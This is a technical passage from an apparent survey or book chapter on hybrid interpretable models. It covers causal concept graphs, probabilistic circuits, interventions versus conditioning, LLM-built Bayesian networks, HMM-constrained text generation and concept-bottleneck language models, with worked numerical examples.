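The first two answers are the same as in the earlier Bayesian network, where seeing a wet road raised the probability of rain from 0.2 and hosing the road did not. The third question, a counterfactual, takes three steps. We infer from the dry road that nobody washed a car, set rain to "yes" while keeping that fact fixed, and recompute the state of the road, which gives an eight in nine chance that it would be wet.

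Probability tables alone are not enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose that, instead of the car washing, a road crew comes on one day in ten and covers the road if it is raining or hoses it if it is not. The probabilities of a wet road are still 0.9 and 0.1, so the first two answers stay the same. But a dry road on a dry day now means that the crew stayed away, so rain would certainly have wet the road, and the third answer is 1. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explain image classifiers with counterfactuals of this kind, and calculate a range of answers when they do not know the functions. In the road example, the range is 0.89 to 1.

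### A graph of the model's own reasoning

In an ordinary concept bottleneck, every concept feeds directly into the answer and no concept affects another. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns during training which concepts affect which others. The network first turns the photograph into a list of numbers for each concept and predicts every concept from its own list. It then predicts each concept a second time, using its own list and the first predictions of the other concepts. A table of weights records how strongly each concept affects every other. Training adjusts the weights, penalises loops and removes weak links. The remaining links form the graph.

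This reduced accuracy only slightly. On celebrity faces, the model got 78.2% of all labels right, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary bottleneck and 79.6% for a plain network. On a set of small photographs, it scored 93.3%, compared with 92.2% for the bottleneck and 94.9% for the plain network.

Correcting a concept also updates everything downstream of it in the graph. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a correction can improve the final prediction but not other concepts. Dominici and colleagues report that, on images of faces, seven corrections raised accuracy on the uncorrected labels by about 15 percentage points.

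The graph also allows a test called blocking. To stop "attractive" from influencing a later concept, a user fixes the concepts that "attractive" feeds into, then changes "attractive" and checks whether the later concept changes too. In the causal model, the remaining effect was exactly zero on every dataset, which follows from the design because no path is left in the graph. In an ordinary bottleneck on faces, about 98% of the effect remained. However, each concept in the causal model still has its own list of numbers from the photograph. If the later concept's list records how attractive the face looks, blocking does not remove that influence.

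Dominici and colleagues say that the graph describes the model's reasoning, not the world. They note that a model could predict smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking, although smoking causes lung cancer. In one of their graphs, "attractive" feeds into "wearing lipstick". In one of their counterfactuals, however, putting lipstick on a face changes it from "not attractive" to "attractive" and adds heavy makeup. An intervention can change only what lies downstream, so the two examples presumably come from different trained models, and neither graph is evidence of lipstick's real effect.

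### A graph meant to match the world

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) want the graph to match real causes. Their example is a concept bottleneck model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough". Both concepts feed into the prediction in the same way, so a user could conclude that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer.

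They obtain the graph in three steps:

1. If no one has chosen and labelled the concepts, a language model proposes them and CLIP labels the images.
2. A search algorithm finds the links that best fit the labels. It leaves a link without a direction if the data fit both directions equally well, as they do for rain and a wet road.
3. A language model with access to relevant documents gives each undirected link a direction or removes it. It judges each link ten times, and the most frequent verdict counts.

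The researchers tested the last two steps on data from networks whose true links they knew:

| Network | True links | Wrong links after the search | Wrong links after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (signals in cells) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

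The language model helped a lot on Sachs and hardly at all on the two largest networks. Even the good results may overstate how well the method works, because these networks are standard examples published between 1988 and 2005, and the language model may have learned their links from the literature. On a new problem, it would have less to draw on, and nobody could count its mistakes.

Once the graph is fixed, the model computes each concept as a weighted sum of the concepts that point to it. A neural network sets these weights separately for each input, so a reader can see how the causes combined in one case, but not a general rule such as how much smoking raises the risk of bronchitis. The flexible weights help accuracy. On chest x-rays, the model scored 80.5%, compared with 80.0% for a plain network and 76.6% for a bottleneck with a fixed weighted sum.

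A test with coloured digits shows how a good graph can help. All the odd digits were green in the training images, and all the even digits were green in the test images. Every model learned to rely on colour and did badly at telling odd from even. When De Felice and colleagues corrected the models' predictions of the digit, the causal model's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement. The other models still used colour as well as the digit. The search had also linked colour to oddness, but the language model removed that link. The improvement therefore came from outside knowledge that a digit's colour does not make it odd, which the training images could not have supplied.

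### A causal graph compiled into a circuit

The causal hybrid by Chen and Zhao turns a given graph into a probabilistic circuit, which can then answer both seeing and doing questions exactly. For rain and a wet road, the circuit computes:

Σ P(rain value) × P(road value | rain value) × (1 if the evidence allows both values, otherwise 0)

To condition on a wet road, we rule out "dry" and run the circuit, which again gives a 0.69 probability of rain. To compute do(road = wet), we first replace every entry in the road's table with 1, because the weather no longer determines whether the road is wet. Rain then contributes 0.2 × 1 and no rain 0.8 × 1, so the probability of rain stays at 0.2. Both calculations are fast if the circuit is small, but a complicated graph can produce a very large one.

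The circuit knows nothing about the particular photograph, and the network knows nothing about how one attribute affects another. Computing the effect of an intervention for one photograph would require a model of how the photograph itself came about, which is rarely available. Chen and Zhao therefore approximate it by combining the two sources in what they call a product of experts:

P(a | x) = N(a)^(1−α) × C(a)^α / Z

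N(a) is the network's probability for a combination of attribute values a, with the corrected attribute fixed at its true value. C(a) is the circuit's probability for the same combination after the intervention, and Z is the constant that makes the results add up to 1. The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the ordinary Neural Probabilistic Circuit, and setting it to 1 removes the influence of the network's predictions for the uncorrected attributes.

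In the digit-addition data, the second digit is one more than the first in 80% of cases. Suppose the network misreads the image and a person corrects the first digit to 3. The circuit then gives the second digit a probability of 0.8 of being 4 and about 0.022 of being 7, while the network gives 0.1 and 0.6.

| Weight α | Score for 4 | Score for 7 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1^0.7 × 0.8^0.3 = 0.19 | 0.6^0.7 × 0.022^0.3 = 0.22 | 7 |
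| 0.9 | 0.1^0.1 × 0.8^0.9 = 0.65 | 0.6^0.1 × 0.022^0.9 = 0.03 | 4 |

The answer depends on α, which someone has to choose. If the network's probabilities were reliable and it classified each digit separately, Bayes' rule would multiply the probabilities from the two sources without weighting them. That gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for 4 and 0.6 × 0.022 = 0.013 for 7, or odds of 6 to 1 in favour of 4. Weighting helps when the network is unreliable, but only if α reflects how unreliable it is. Chen and Zhao chose α on validation data for ordinary images and fixed it at 0.9 for images unlike the training data. They suggest setting it separately for each image in future work.

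On ordinary test data, the causal hybrid performed about as well as five other designs and was slightly ahead on most of the four datasets. Larger differences appeared when the researchers turned the images upside down, which cut the network's accuracy on digits from over 92% to below 20%. With one attribute corrected, the causal hybrid beat the next best system by 23% on digit addition, and with two corrected, it led by 24% on celebrity faces.

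These gains depend heavily on how the test data were made. On upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as α approached 1, so the best policy was to ignore the network's prediction for every uncorrected attribute. For digits, a program could take the corrected first digit, guess that the second is one higher, and get the sum right about 80% of the time without using the image. The result shows that the circuit had learned this regularity and used it more than the other systems did, but not that the hybrid can read unfamiliar images. In an application where attributes depend on each other only weakly, correcting one would do little to help the circuit infer the others.

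### Is a correction an intervention?

A correction gives the model a fact that was already true, without changing anything in the world, and that fact is evidence about its causes as well as its effects. Chen and Zhao nevertheless treat a correction as do(), and De Felice and colleagues describe corrections as a special case of do().

In the hybrid that read a photograph of the road, the network gave "wet" a probability of 0.8, and the probability of rain was 0.56. If a person then confirms that the road is wet, conditioning on this fact raises the probability of rain to 0.69, as it should, because a wet road is evidence of rain. Treating the correction as the intervention do(road = wet) would wrongly lower the probability to 0.2, as if the person had hosed the road.

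Chen and Zhao motivate their design by saying that knowing a patient smokes should raise the probability of lung cancer. Here do() and conditioning give the same result, provided that nothing else causes both smoking and cancer. They differ in the other direction, because knowing that a patient has lung cancer should raise the probability that the patient smokes, but do() would leave it unchanged. Dominici and colleagues distinguish corrections from interventions, but their corrections also change only downstream concepts.

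Two effects of a common cause raise the same problem. Park gives the example of earrings and a necklace, which tend to go together because people who dress up often wear both. Three in four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one in four people without. If a user corrects "earrings" to present, the probability of a necklace should become 0.75. Under do(), it would stay at the overall average, because putting earrings on someone does not give them a necklace.

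Several designs do condition. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2024, treat the concepts' raw scores as jointly normal, with a correlation between each pair. After a correction, they set the corrected concept's score to a plausible value and update the other scores through the correlations. Park points out that this is approximate, because the update starts from that value and not from the concept being present. Park's own model updates exactly with Bayes' rule. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids the causal question by using the meanings of words. In its model, switching off "animal" also switches off "dog", which is right because every dog is an animal.

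The published experiments cannot settle which update works better. Chen and Zhao always correct causes before their effects. By the time they correct an attribute, all its causes are known, so conditioning has no causes left to revise and the circuit gives the same probabilities as do(). De Felice and colleagues also correct causes first. It would be more informative to correct an effect first and measure whether the model's predictions about its causes improve. Such corrections are common in practice, since a symptom is often easier to check than the disease causing it.

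De Felice and colleagues argue that an advantage of causal updates is that they do not pass corrections along accidental correlations. This can matter when conditions change. With the coloured digits, a model that conditioned on "green" would conclude that the digit was odd and be wrong in the test images. However, the protection comes from the missing arrow between colour and oddness. In a graph with neither that arrow nor a common cause, conditioning on colour does not change the prediction for oddness either. When a correlation is stable, as the one between earrings and necklaces may be, ignoring it discards useful evidence.

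The system should therefore condition on the true value when a user corrects a concept the network got wrong, and use do() when a user asks what would happen if the patient's blood pressure were treated. Both calculations run on the same causal circuit, so a hybrid could offer both.

Chen and Zhao also require that the answer never causes an attribute, a restriction that affects diagnosis. It suits digit addition, where the digits determine the sum, but in the retinopathy example the disease causes the haemorrhages. On the Asia network, they predict shortness of breath, a symptom, from diseases and other facts, whereas a doctor usually needs to predict the disease from the symptoms.

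### Effects inside the network

A claim about what a concept does inside a model is much easier to check than a claim about what it does in the world, because researchers can change the model as often as they like. Bjøru and colleagues explain the difference by separating a prediction from the attribute being predicted. A person's smile causes the pixels in a photo, and those pixels cause the model to predict "smiling". If we change the model's "smiling" unit, we learn how the model uses it but nothing about faces. The Charles River team made changes of this kind in DARPA's programme.

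*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) makes only claims of this kind. Its system, CCW-Net, replaces the final stage of a trained network with a layer of concepts and a new output stage. Each concept is a short list of numbers or, in some versions, a single number. The magnitude of the list shows whether the concept is present, and the individual numbers can show how, such as how sharply a car is turning. The output depends on the input only through these concepts.

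Each concept's effect on the bird predictions was measured by setting it to absent and recording how far the output moved. In CCW-Net, 91.3% of the total movement came from concepts labelled as present. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, only 41.6% did, although the bottleneck predicted 97.7% of concepts correctly. The other 58.4% came from concepts that were supposed to be absent already, whose small leftover scores were still influencing the output. An explanation of the bottleneck's prediction that listed only the concepts present in the photograph would therefore have left out most of the concepts' effect on it.

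In tasks with a simulated aircraft and a simulated car, Rountree and colleagues also trained the system to meet three criteria: present concepts should together produce the right output, their contributions should add up, and absent concepts should have no effect. For the aircraft, this training raised the share of the effect due to present concepts from 88.1% to 94.5%. An earlier design reached 50.0%, the share expected if present concepts mattered no more than absent ones. For the car, the training made little difference, and most of the improvement came from the architecture.

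These criteria don't suit every task. To enforce the last one, the researchers replace an absent concept with a version that is present, and penalise any change in the output. But giving a white gull the black wings of a crow should change a bird classifier's answer. Absence can also be evidence, as when a lack of exudates lowered the probability of severe retinopathy from 0.60 to 0.43. The requirement that contributions add up also works against answers that depend on a combination of concepts, such as whether a lorry may enter a town at the weekend.

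The measurements are still useful for checking other hybrids, because they can reveal changes that a developer would miss by monitoring only concept accuracy. In a separate test on the aircraft task, making 10% of the concept labels wrong lowered concept accuracy only from 96.4% to 96.2%, but it reduced the share carried by present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%.

### What observations cannot settle

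Causal claims about the world need assumptions that no amount of ordinary training data can replace. The two networks for rain and a wet road, with opposite arrows, fitted every observation equally well but predicted different effects from hosing the road.

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2020, shows that this is the normal situation. The hierarchy's three levels are seeing, doing and imagining otherwise. For almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. The exceptions have measure zero, as the single number 0.5 does among the numbers between 0 and 1.

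Xia and colleagues proved that even a powerful neural network cannot be relied on to find the true causes from observations alone. They studied structural causal models in which every function is a neural network and the background variables are random numbers between 0 and 1. For any structural causal model without loops whose variables have finitely many values, some neural model of this kind gives the same answers to all three kinds of question. But for almost every such structural causal model, other neural models match all the observations and give different answers about interventions. Training on observations provides no basis for choosing the right one, and more data or larger networks do not help, because the wrong models fit perfectly too.

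A causal graph can help us calculate effects that the data alone don't determine. An effect is identifiable if every model that fits both the graph and the observations gives the same value for it, and we can then calculate it without an experiment. Xia and colleagues developed an algorithm that decides whether an effect is identifiable and, if it is, trains a neural model to estimate it. Their graphs can mark pairs of variables that may share a hidden cause, whereas Chen and Zhao's hybrid assumes that no variables share one.

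A hidden common cause can produce a large error. Suppose people open umbrellas almost exactly when it rains, and a dataset records umbrellas and wet roads but not rain. Roads are wet about 90% of the time when umbrellas are open and 10% of the time when they are closed. A model with an arrow from umbrellas to roads fits these figures and implies that opening every umbrella in town would give the roads a 90% chance of being wet. The true chance is 26%, the same as if nobody had intervened.

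If the dataset also recorded rain, and included some days when umbrellas and rain did not coincide, we could compare roads in the same weather:

P(wet | do(umbrellas open)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The first term covers rainy days and the second covers dry ones. Within each kind of weather, umbrellas make no difference. The calculation works only because we know rain is the common cause and have measured it.

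For the hybrids in this section, these conditions are hardest to meet with photographs of faces. Chen and Zhao drew their graph by hand for five attributes, including "attractive", "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". Dressing up for an event could affect several of these, as it affects both earrings and necklaces in Park's example, but it is not in the graph. The graph may still improve predictions after a correction, since that only requires the attributes to occur together as it describes, but it does not justify claims about the effects of wearing lipstick.

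An inaccurate graph can also make an unfair system look fair, and *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that someone could choose one deliberately to conceal a bias. De Felice and colleagues built an artificial hiring task where "attractive" affects "qualified", which in turn affects "should be hired". Fixing "qualified" reduced the measured effect of "attractive" to zero in their model. But if a company left the arrow from "attractive" to "qualified" out of its graph, the measured effect would be zero from the start, even if the network judged attractive applicants to be better qualified from their photographs. An auditor would have to change the photographs themselves to detect this.

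## Language models paired with trees, Bayesian networks and circuits

When the input is text, the neural part can be a language model, a network trained to predict words. Developers can then detect concepts without labelled training examples by asking the model, for example, whether a doctor's note mentions chest pain. Researchers have combined language models with readable or tractable models in three ways. A language model can supply the ingredients for a small model that makes the decision, a tractable model can steer the language model's choice of words, or developers can build a layer of named concepts into the language model itself.

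### A Bayesian network built from a language model's answers

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, describe a system that chooses between two outcomes, such as building or not building a charging station for electric cars at a given site. It works in four steps:

1. The language model writes ten sentences about situations that would favour each outcome and condenses them into factors, such as traffic (busy or quiet). It also states which outcome each value supports, and the system drops factors that make no difference.
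2. The language model rates 128 random combinations of values on a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The system converts the ratings to numbers and learns one probability per factor value to fit them.
3. For a particular site, the language model decides which values the description implies.
4. A small Bayesian network computes the answer, averaging over the values of any factor that the description leaves open.

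For a complete combination of values f, the probability of outcome O is:

P(O | f) = Πⱼ pⱼ / (Πⱼ pⱼ + Πⱼ (1 − pⱼ))

Here pⱼ is the probability of the outcome given only the value of factor j. The formula is equivalent to multiplying odds. Suppose the probability of building is 0.8 given busy traffic, 0.7 given no chargers nearby, and 0.2 given several nearby. A busy site without chargers nearby then has odds of 4 × 7/3 = 9.3 to 1 in favour of building, or a probability of 0.90. A busy site with several chargers nearby has even odds, or a probability of 0.50. If the description mentions only the traffic, the answer is the average of these two probabilities, 0.70.

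A planner can see from this calculation that finding out about nearby chargers would help. Feng and colleagues used the network to generate follow-up questions in this way. Crowdworkers preferred these questions to the language model's own in 53% of cases and preferred the language model's in 33%.

The explanation covers only the fourth step. The factors, the probabilities and the judgement that "on a busy highway" implies busy traffic come from the language model. Feng and colleagues examined cases that the system got wrong but the same language model, Llama 2, got right when it answered directly. They traced 57% of these errors to missing factors, 30% to matching a description with the wrong values, and 13% to inaccurate probabilities. A careful reader could find many errors of the first two kinds by comparing the listed factors with the description, but checking the arithmetic would not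 reveal them.

### Are the probabilities right?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses two common methods to get probabilities from language models in a game of 20 questions. For ordinary models, it reads off the probability of the word "yes" or "no". For models that reason before answering, it prompts for the probability as a number.

Feng and colleagues could not check such numbers directly, because the seven people they asked for probabilities disagreed. Instead, they showed people 350 pairs of descriptions that favoured the same outcome and asked which favoured it more, or whether they were equal. On an F1 score where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.33, BIRD scored 0.59 with Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. Without BIRD, the same model scored 0.27 when they used its word probabilities and 0.30 when they asked it for a number. One likely reason for the low scores is that language models often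 give similar descriptions the same number, but only 12% of the pairs were equal. GPT-4 scored 0.29 when given the descriptions separately and 0.54 when given both at once.

The test supports the order of BIRD's probabilities, but it cannot show whether an outcome with a probability of 0.70 happens 70% of the time. The exact learned probabilities also contributed little to the score, which was still 0.57 when Feng and colleagues replaced them with 0.75 for values that support an outcome, 0.25 for those that oppose it and 0.50 for neutral ones.

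BIRD's advantage was smaller when it only had to choose the right outcome. The table compares it with Llama 3.1 reasoning step by step:

| Task | BIRD | Llama 3.1 alone | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events (Today) | 74.3% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Planning (Plasma) | 73.0% | 71.5% | 19% |
| Common sense (Common2Sense) | 92.3% | 90.8% | 27% |

The last column shows how often BIRD gave no answer because the description matched none of the factors. With the older Llama 2, BIRD did worse than the language model alone on two of the three tasks.

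Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept the unmatched cases in a similar ranking test, in which BIRD scored 0.42 and their own system, *ANCHOR*, scored 0.61. ANCHOR collects many more factors than BIRD, groups them by theme and searches for the ones relevant to each description. A longer list makes double counting more likely. "Busy road" and "major travel route" describe much the same fact, but if each had a probability of 0.8, the formula would combine them into 0.94. ANCHOR therefore adds a second Bayesian network, in which related factors share a hidden variable, and averages the two networks' answers.

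With Qwen2.5-72B as its language model, ANCHOR was 81.7% accurate on the order of events and 76.4% on planning. Qwen2.5-72B alone scored 71.3% and 74.5%. DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, scored 80.3% and 85.0% without a Bayesian network, so on planning a better language model helped more than adding the network. Both language models date from 2024, and the network may add less to current ones.

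The language model also chooses ANCHOR's hidden variables, and Qiu and colleagues warn that the model may add structure that isn't there. Adding the second network raised the ranking score from 0.51 to 0.60, which shows that the grouping is useful but not that it is correct. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) obtains a whole graph from a single query. Testing correctness directly requires a known graph for comparison, as in the experiments by De Felice and colleagues.

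### Trees that test a text

At each split in a decision tree, a language model can answer a yes-or-no question, such as "does this note mention chest pain?". The user can read the path through the tree but can't see how the model reached each answer. Text bottleneck models have the same limit. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as using GPT-4 to label the concepts in a text and a weighted sum to turn the labels into an answer.

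Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, avoid this by using the language model only to build the tree. If a split tests for the phrase "chest pain", the language model can suggest related phrases to add to the test. The finished tree searches the text for these phrases, so a person can check every step. It often needs less than a thousandth of the time or memory of a language model. A second version, which adds up a contribution from each phrase, outperformed some much larger models of the time. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) pursues the same goal with language models that write code.

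Searching for phrases can also produce errors. A note that reads "patient denies chest pain" passes a test for the phrase "chest pain". A language model would probably recognise the denial, but nobody could trace how it did so. A hospital has to choose between a crude test that staff can check completely and a better one that they can only check against examples.

### Steering a language model's words

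In the second arrangement, the language model writes the text and a tractable model makes sure that it meets a constraint, such as containing the word "winter". A language model gives probabilities only for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). Using it to calculate the probability that "winter" will appear somewhere in the next 20 words would mean considering every possible continuation, of which there are about 10⁹⁴ with a vocabulary of 50,000.

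Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, use a hidden Markov model for this calculation. Their system, GeLaTo, chooses each word by the rule:

P(next word | text so far, constraint) ∝ P_LM(next word | text so far) × P_HMM(constraint will be met | text so far and next word)

The sign ∝ means that the products must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "They stayed indoors all", and the language model gives "day" a probability of 0.9 and "winter" 0.1. If the next word is "day", the hidden Markov model gives a probability of 0.05 that "winter" will appear later. If the next word is "winter", the constraint is already met, so this probability is 1. The products are 0.045 and 0.1, and scaling them raises the probability of "winter" to 0.69.

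The hidden Markov model can compute its factor exactly because, once we know its current state, earlier words make no difference to what comes next. Consider a model with two states. In the "weather" state, each word is "winter" with probability 0.2, and in the "other" state it never is. After a word from the weather state, the next word comes from the same state half of the time. After a word from the other state, it comes from the weather state a quarter of the time. We can fill in the probability that "winter" will appear one row at a time:

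| Words left | Now in "weather" | Now in "other" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.108 |

In the first row, 0.10 is 0.5 × 0.2. With two words left, the probability that the next word is "winter" is again 0.10. If it isn't, the last word still could be, with the probability given in the first row. This adds 0.4 × 0.10 for staying in the weather state and 0.5 × 0.05 for leaving it, for a total of 0.165. Each further row needs only the row before it, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The program never observes the state, but it can compute the probability of each state from the text so far and weight the table's columns accordingly. This method doesn't work for a language model, because its prediction can depend on every earlier word.

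The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, which only approximates the language model. Zhang and colleagues train the hidden Markov model on text generated by the language model. The rule also assumes that meeting the constraint and writing fluently are independent, given the text so far. This assumption fails if the language model has already learned to follow such constraints, in which case they use a weighted combination of the two models' predictions.

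A poor approximation can make the text worse, but it cannot break the constraint, because any word that makes the constraint impossible to meet gets a probability of zero. Zhang and colleagues report that GeLaTo met the constraints every time. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) extends the method to any constraint that can be checked by a finite automaton, a device that reads the text word by word and keeps track of a fixed number of situations, such as "winter has appeared" and "winter has not appeared yet". The resulting system, Ctrl-G, combined a language model with 7 billion parameters and a hidden Markov model with 2 billion, and it beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under such constraints. Current language models probably follow these instructions more reliably than GPT-4 did, but prompting alone does not guarantee that the text meets the constraint.

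A typical hidden Markov model for GPT-2, described in *Norm-Q* (2025), is tractable but not readable, with 4,096 unnamed states and 223 million parameters. Users can still read the constraint and check that the text meets it. They can also see how much the constraint raised or lowered the probability of each word, but not why the language model favoured that word.

Some constraints do not fit this scheme. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that finite automata cannot describe most programming languages, because these allow brackets nested to any depth. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that style and safety have no simple logical definition, and uses the hidden Markov model to estimate such qualities in the text still to come. The guarantee is lost for these qualities, because a classifier has to decide, for example, what counts as toxic.

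Hidden Markov models also make little use of context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that one gave almost the same predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" is much more likely to follow the first. In the paper's version, a small neural layer sets the probabilities of the current state from the language model's representation of the text, and the hidden Markov model computes the rest as before. This lowered average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015 and increased generation time by 14%.

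Researchers have also applied the rule to output formats and reasoning. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) gives the language model only the task and leaves the format to the tractable model. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G during training to make a language model try out particular reasoning structures.

### Named concepts inside a language model

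The third arrangement puts a concept layer near the end of the language model, so that each word's score is a sum of contributions from concepts. In 2024, *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* described models that predict protein sequences, with up to 3 billion parameters and over 700 concepts, and were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained the largest such model for ordinary text, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

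Its concepts come from an automated pipeline that tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into a list and labelled the training text. For each word, the network produces a list of numbers, and the concept layer splits this list into three parts: named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and a remainder. The score of a possible next word y is:

score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

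kᵢ measures how active named concept i is, Kᵢ is the list of numbers that represents that concept, and W_y is the list that represents the word. The second term does the same for unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. In an invented example, the word "goal" scores 5.0, of which "football" contributes 2.7, "match reports" 0.5, unnamed concepts 1.3 and the remainder 0.5.

These contributions always add up exactly because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The sum would be just as exact if the concepts were random lists of numbers, so it is little evidence that the split is meaningful. Training has to make the split meaningful by penalising wrong concept predictions and randomly removing part of the remainder so that the model relies on it less. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder entirely, which would make the layer a true bottleneck, but kept it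 because performance dropped too much.

They report that concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so the share a user can read may be much smaller. The names fit moderately well. Another language model rated how well each name matches the words its concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

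The explanation covers the step from active concepts to the next word, but not how the network computed that "football" was active. The same was true of "red" in the road-sign recogniser. If the model answers a medical question wrongly, the user may learn that "cardiology" contributed to a word, but not which step of the reasoning failed.

The cost in quality is hard to isolate. The table shows average benchmark scores for Steerling and some open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025:

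| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say the base model performs within about 10% of its peers' average, although the peers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, it performs about a quarter below the average. Differences in training data and computation could explain much of either gap.

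A fairer test compares small models with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation, and that the penalty does not grow. But the concept list was the same length at every model size, so the layer made up about 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling. They acknowledge that this worsened the performance of the smallest models and made the improvement with size look faster than it is.

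Users can also try to steer the output by strengthening a concept. In the first version of Steerling, about a third of less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. After further training that included practice with steering, its score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of expressing the concept and writing well. Describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 with the first version.

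## Where the combinations lose expressiveness

Steerling is one of several hybrids that scored lower than comparable plain networks. A hybrid can score lower because no setting of its parameters represents the right function, because training fails to find the right setting, or because it cannot compute its own answer exactly.

A decision tree with one question can't represent the town's rule of admitting lorries only at weekends and cars only on weekdays, however much data it learns from. A tree with two levels can represent the rule, but greedy learning may miss it because neither question improves the prediction by itself. Any tree can compute its answer easily, but the system for cooking videos had to estimate its answers from 100 random runs. A better training method can fix a learning failure, and more computing time can improve an estimate, but neither helps a model that can't represent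 the function.

Trees and circuits can represent any function of yes-or-no variables if they are large enough, so limiting their size also limits what they can express. A missing concept or an independence assumption is a stricter limit, because making the model larger does not remove it.

### Concepts that leave out part of the answer

A hybrid that knows only a sign's colour and shape can't tell a 30 km/h limit from an 80 km/h limit. Any rule that reads the true concept values has to give both signs the same answer, so the best it can do is give the more common one. The highest accuracy it can reach is:

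cap = Σ_c P(c) × max_y P(y | c)

Here c is a combination of concept values and y is an answer. Suppose the concepts determine the answer in 85% of cases, and the other 15% fall in groups with identical concept values that are split evenly between two answers. Accuracy is then capped at 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 92.5%. Replacing the table after the concepts with a circuit, a tree or another neural network would not raise this cap.

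Chen and colleagues rule this problem out with the sufficient-attributes assumption, which they call mild. The assumption is reasonable for road signs but less so for their animal photographs. When an attribute has several values, they draw one at random to build the data for the learned circuit. No row therefore lists a zebra as both black and white, and the circuit loses that fact.

A developer can estimate the cap on accuracy by grouping labelled cases by their concept values and counting the cases that have the most common answer in their group. With many concepts, the estimate is too high because most groups contain a single case, which always counts as correct. The bird labels of Koh and colleagues are an exception, since every photograph of a species has the same 112 values. Unless two species share all 112, the cap is 100%, and the bottleneck's lower accuracy on birds must have another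 cause, such as the network's mistakes in predicting the concepts.

A hybrid can also score above its cap because predicted concept values may carry more information than their names suggest, so such a score is a sign of leakage.

### Concepts treated as independent

The blurred sign from earlier is equally likely to be a red octagon or a blue circle, but a hybrid that treats colour and shape as independent gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. It therefore assigns half the probability to red circles and blue octagons, which the evidence has ruled out. With the probabilities in the earlier stop-sign table, the correct probability of a stop sign is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50, but the hybrid computes 0.26.

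No other choice of probabilities avoids this. Let p be the probability of red and q the probability of an octagon. Ruling out a red circle requires p × (1 − q) = 0, and ruling out a blue octagon requires (1 − p) × q = 0. Both equations hold only if p and q are both 1 or both 0, which makes the hybrid certain of one sign. It therefore can't be unsure between the two possible signs without also giving some probability to an impossible one.

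The independence assumption causes errors when uncertainty about one attribute depends on uncertainty about another. It causes none when a photograph is sharp enough to make both attributes certain, because the product of their probabilities is then correct.

The independence assumption can also affect training. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* with a traffic light example, in which a network learns from the rule that red and green are never on together. A model that treats the lights as independent breaks the rule with probability P(red) × P(green), which is zero only if the model assigns one of the lights a probability of zero. The rule doesn't specify which light that should be. They proved that an independent model satisfies a rule with probability 1 if and only if the values it assigns probability 1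 are enough to guarantee the rule.

In digit addition, no single digit guarantees a sum of 3, so the model has to be certain of both. The possible solutions (0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0) are isolated points, and a gradual move from one to another passes through models that get the sum wrong. A model that can represent every distribution over pairs of digits can move between them without any loss. This result applies to the model's output probabilities, but training adjusts the network's weights, so the result doesn't directly predict how training will go.

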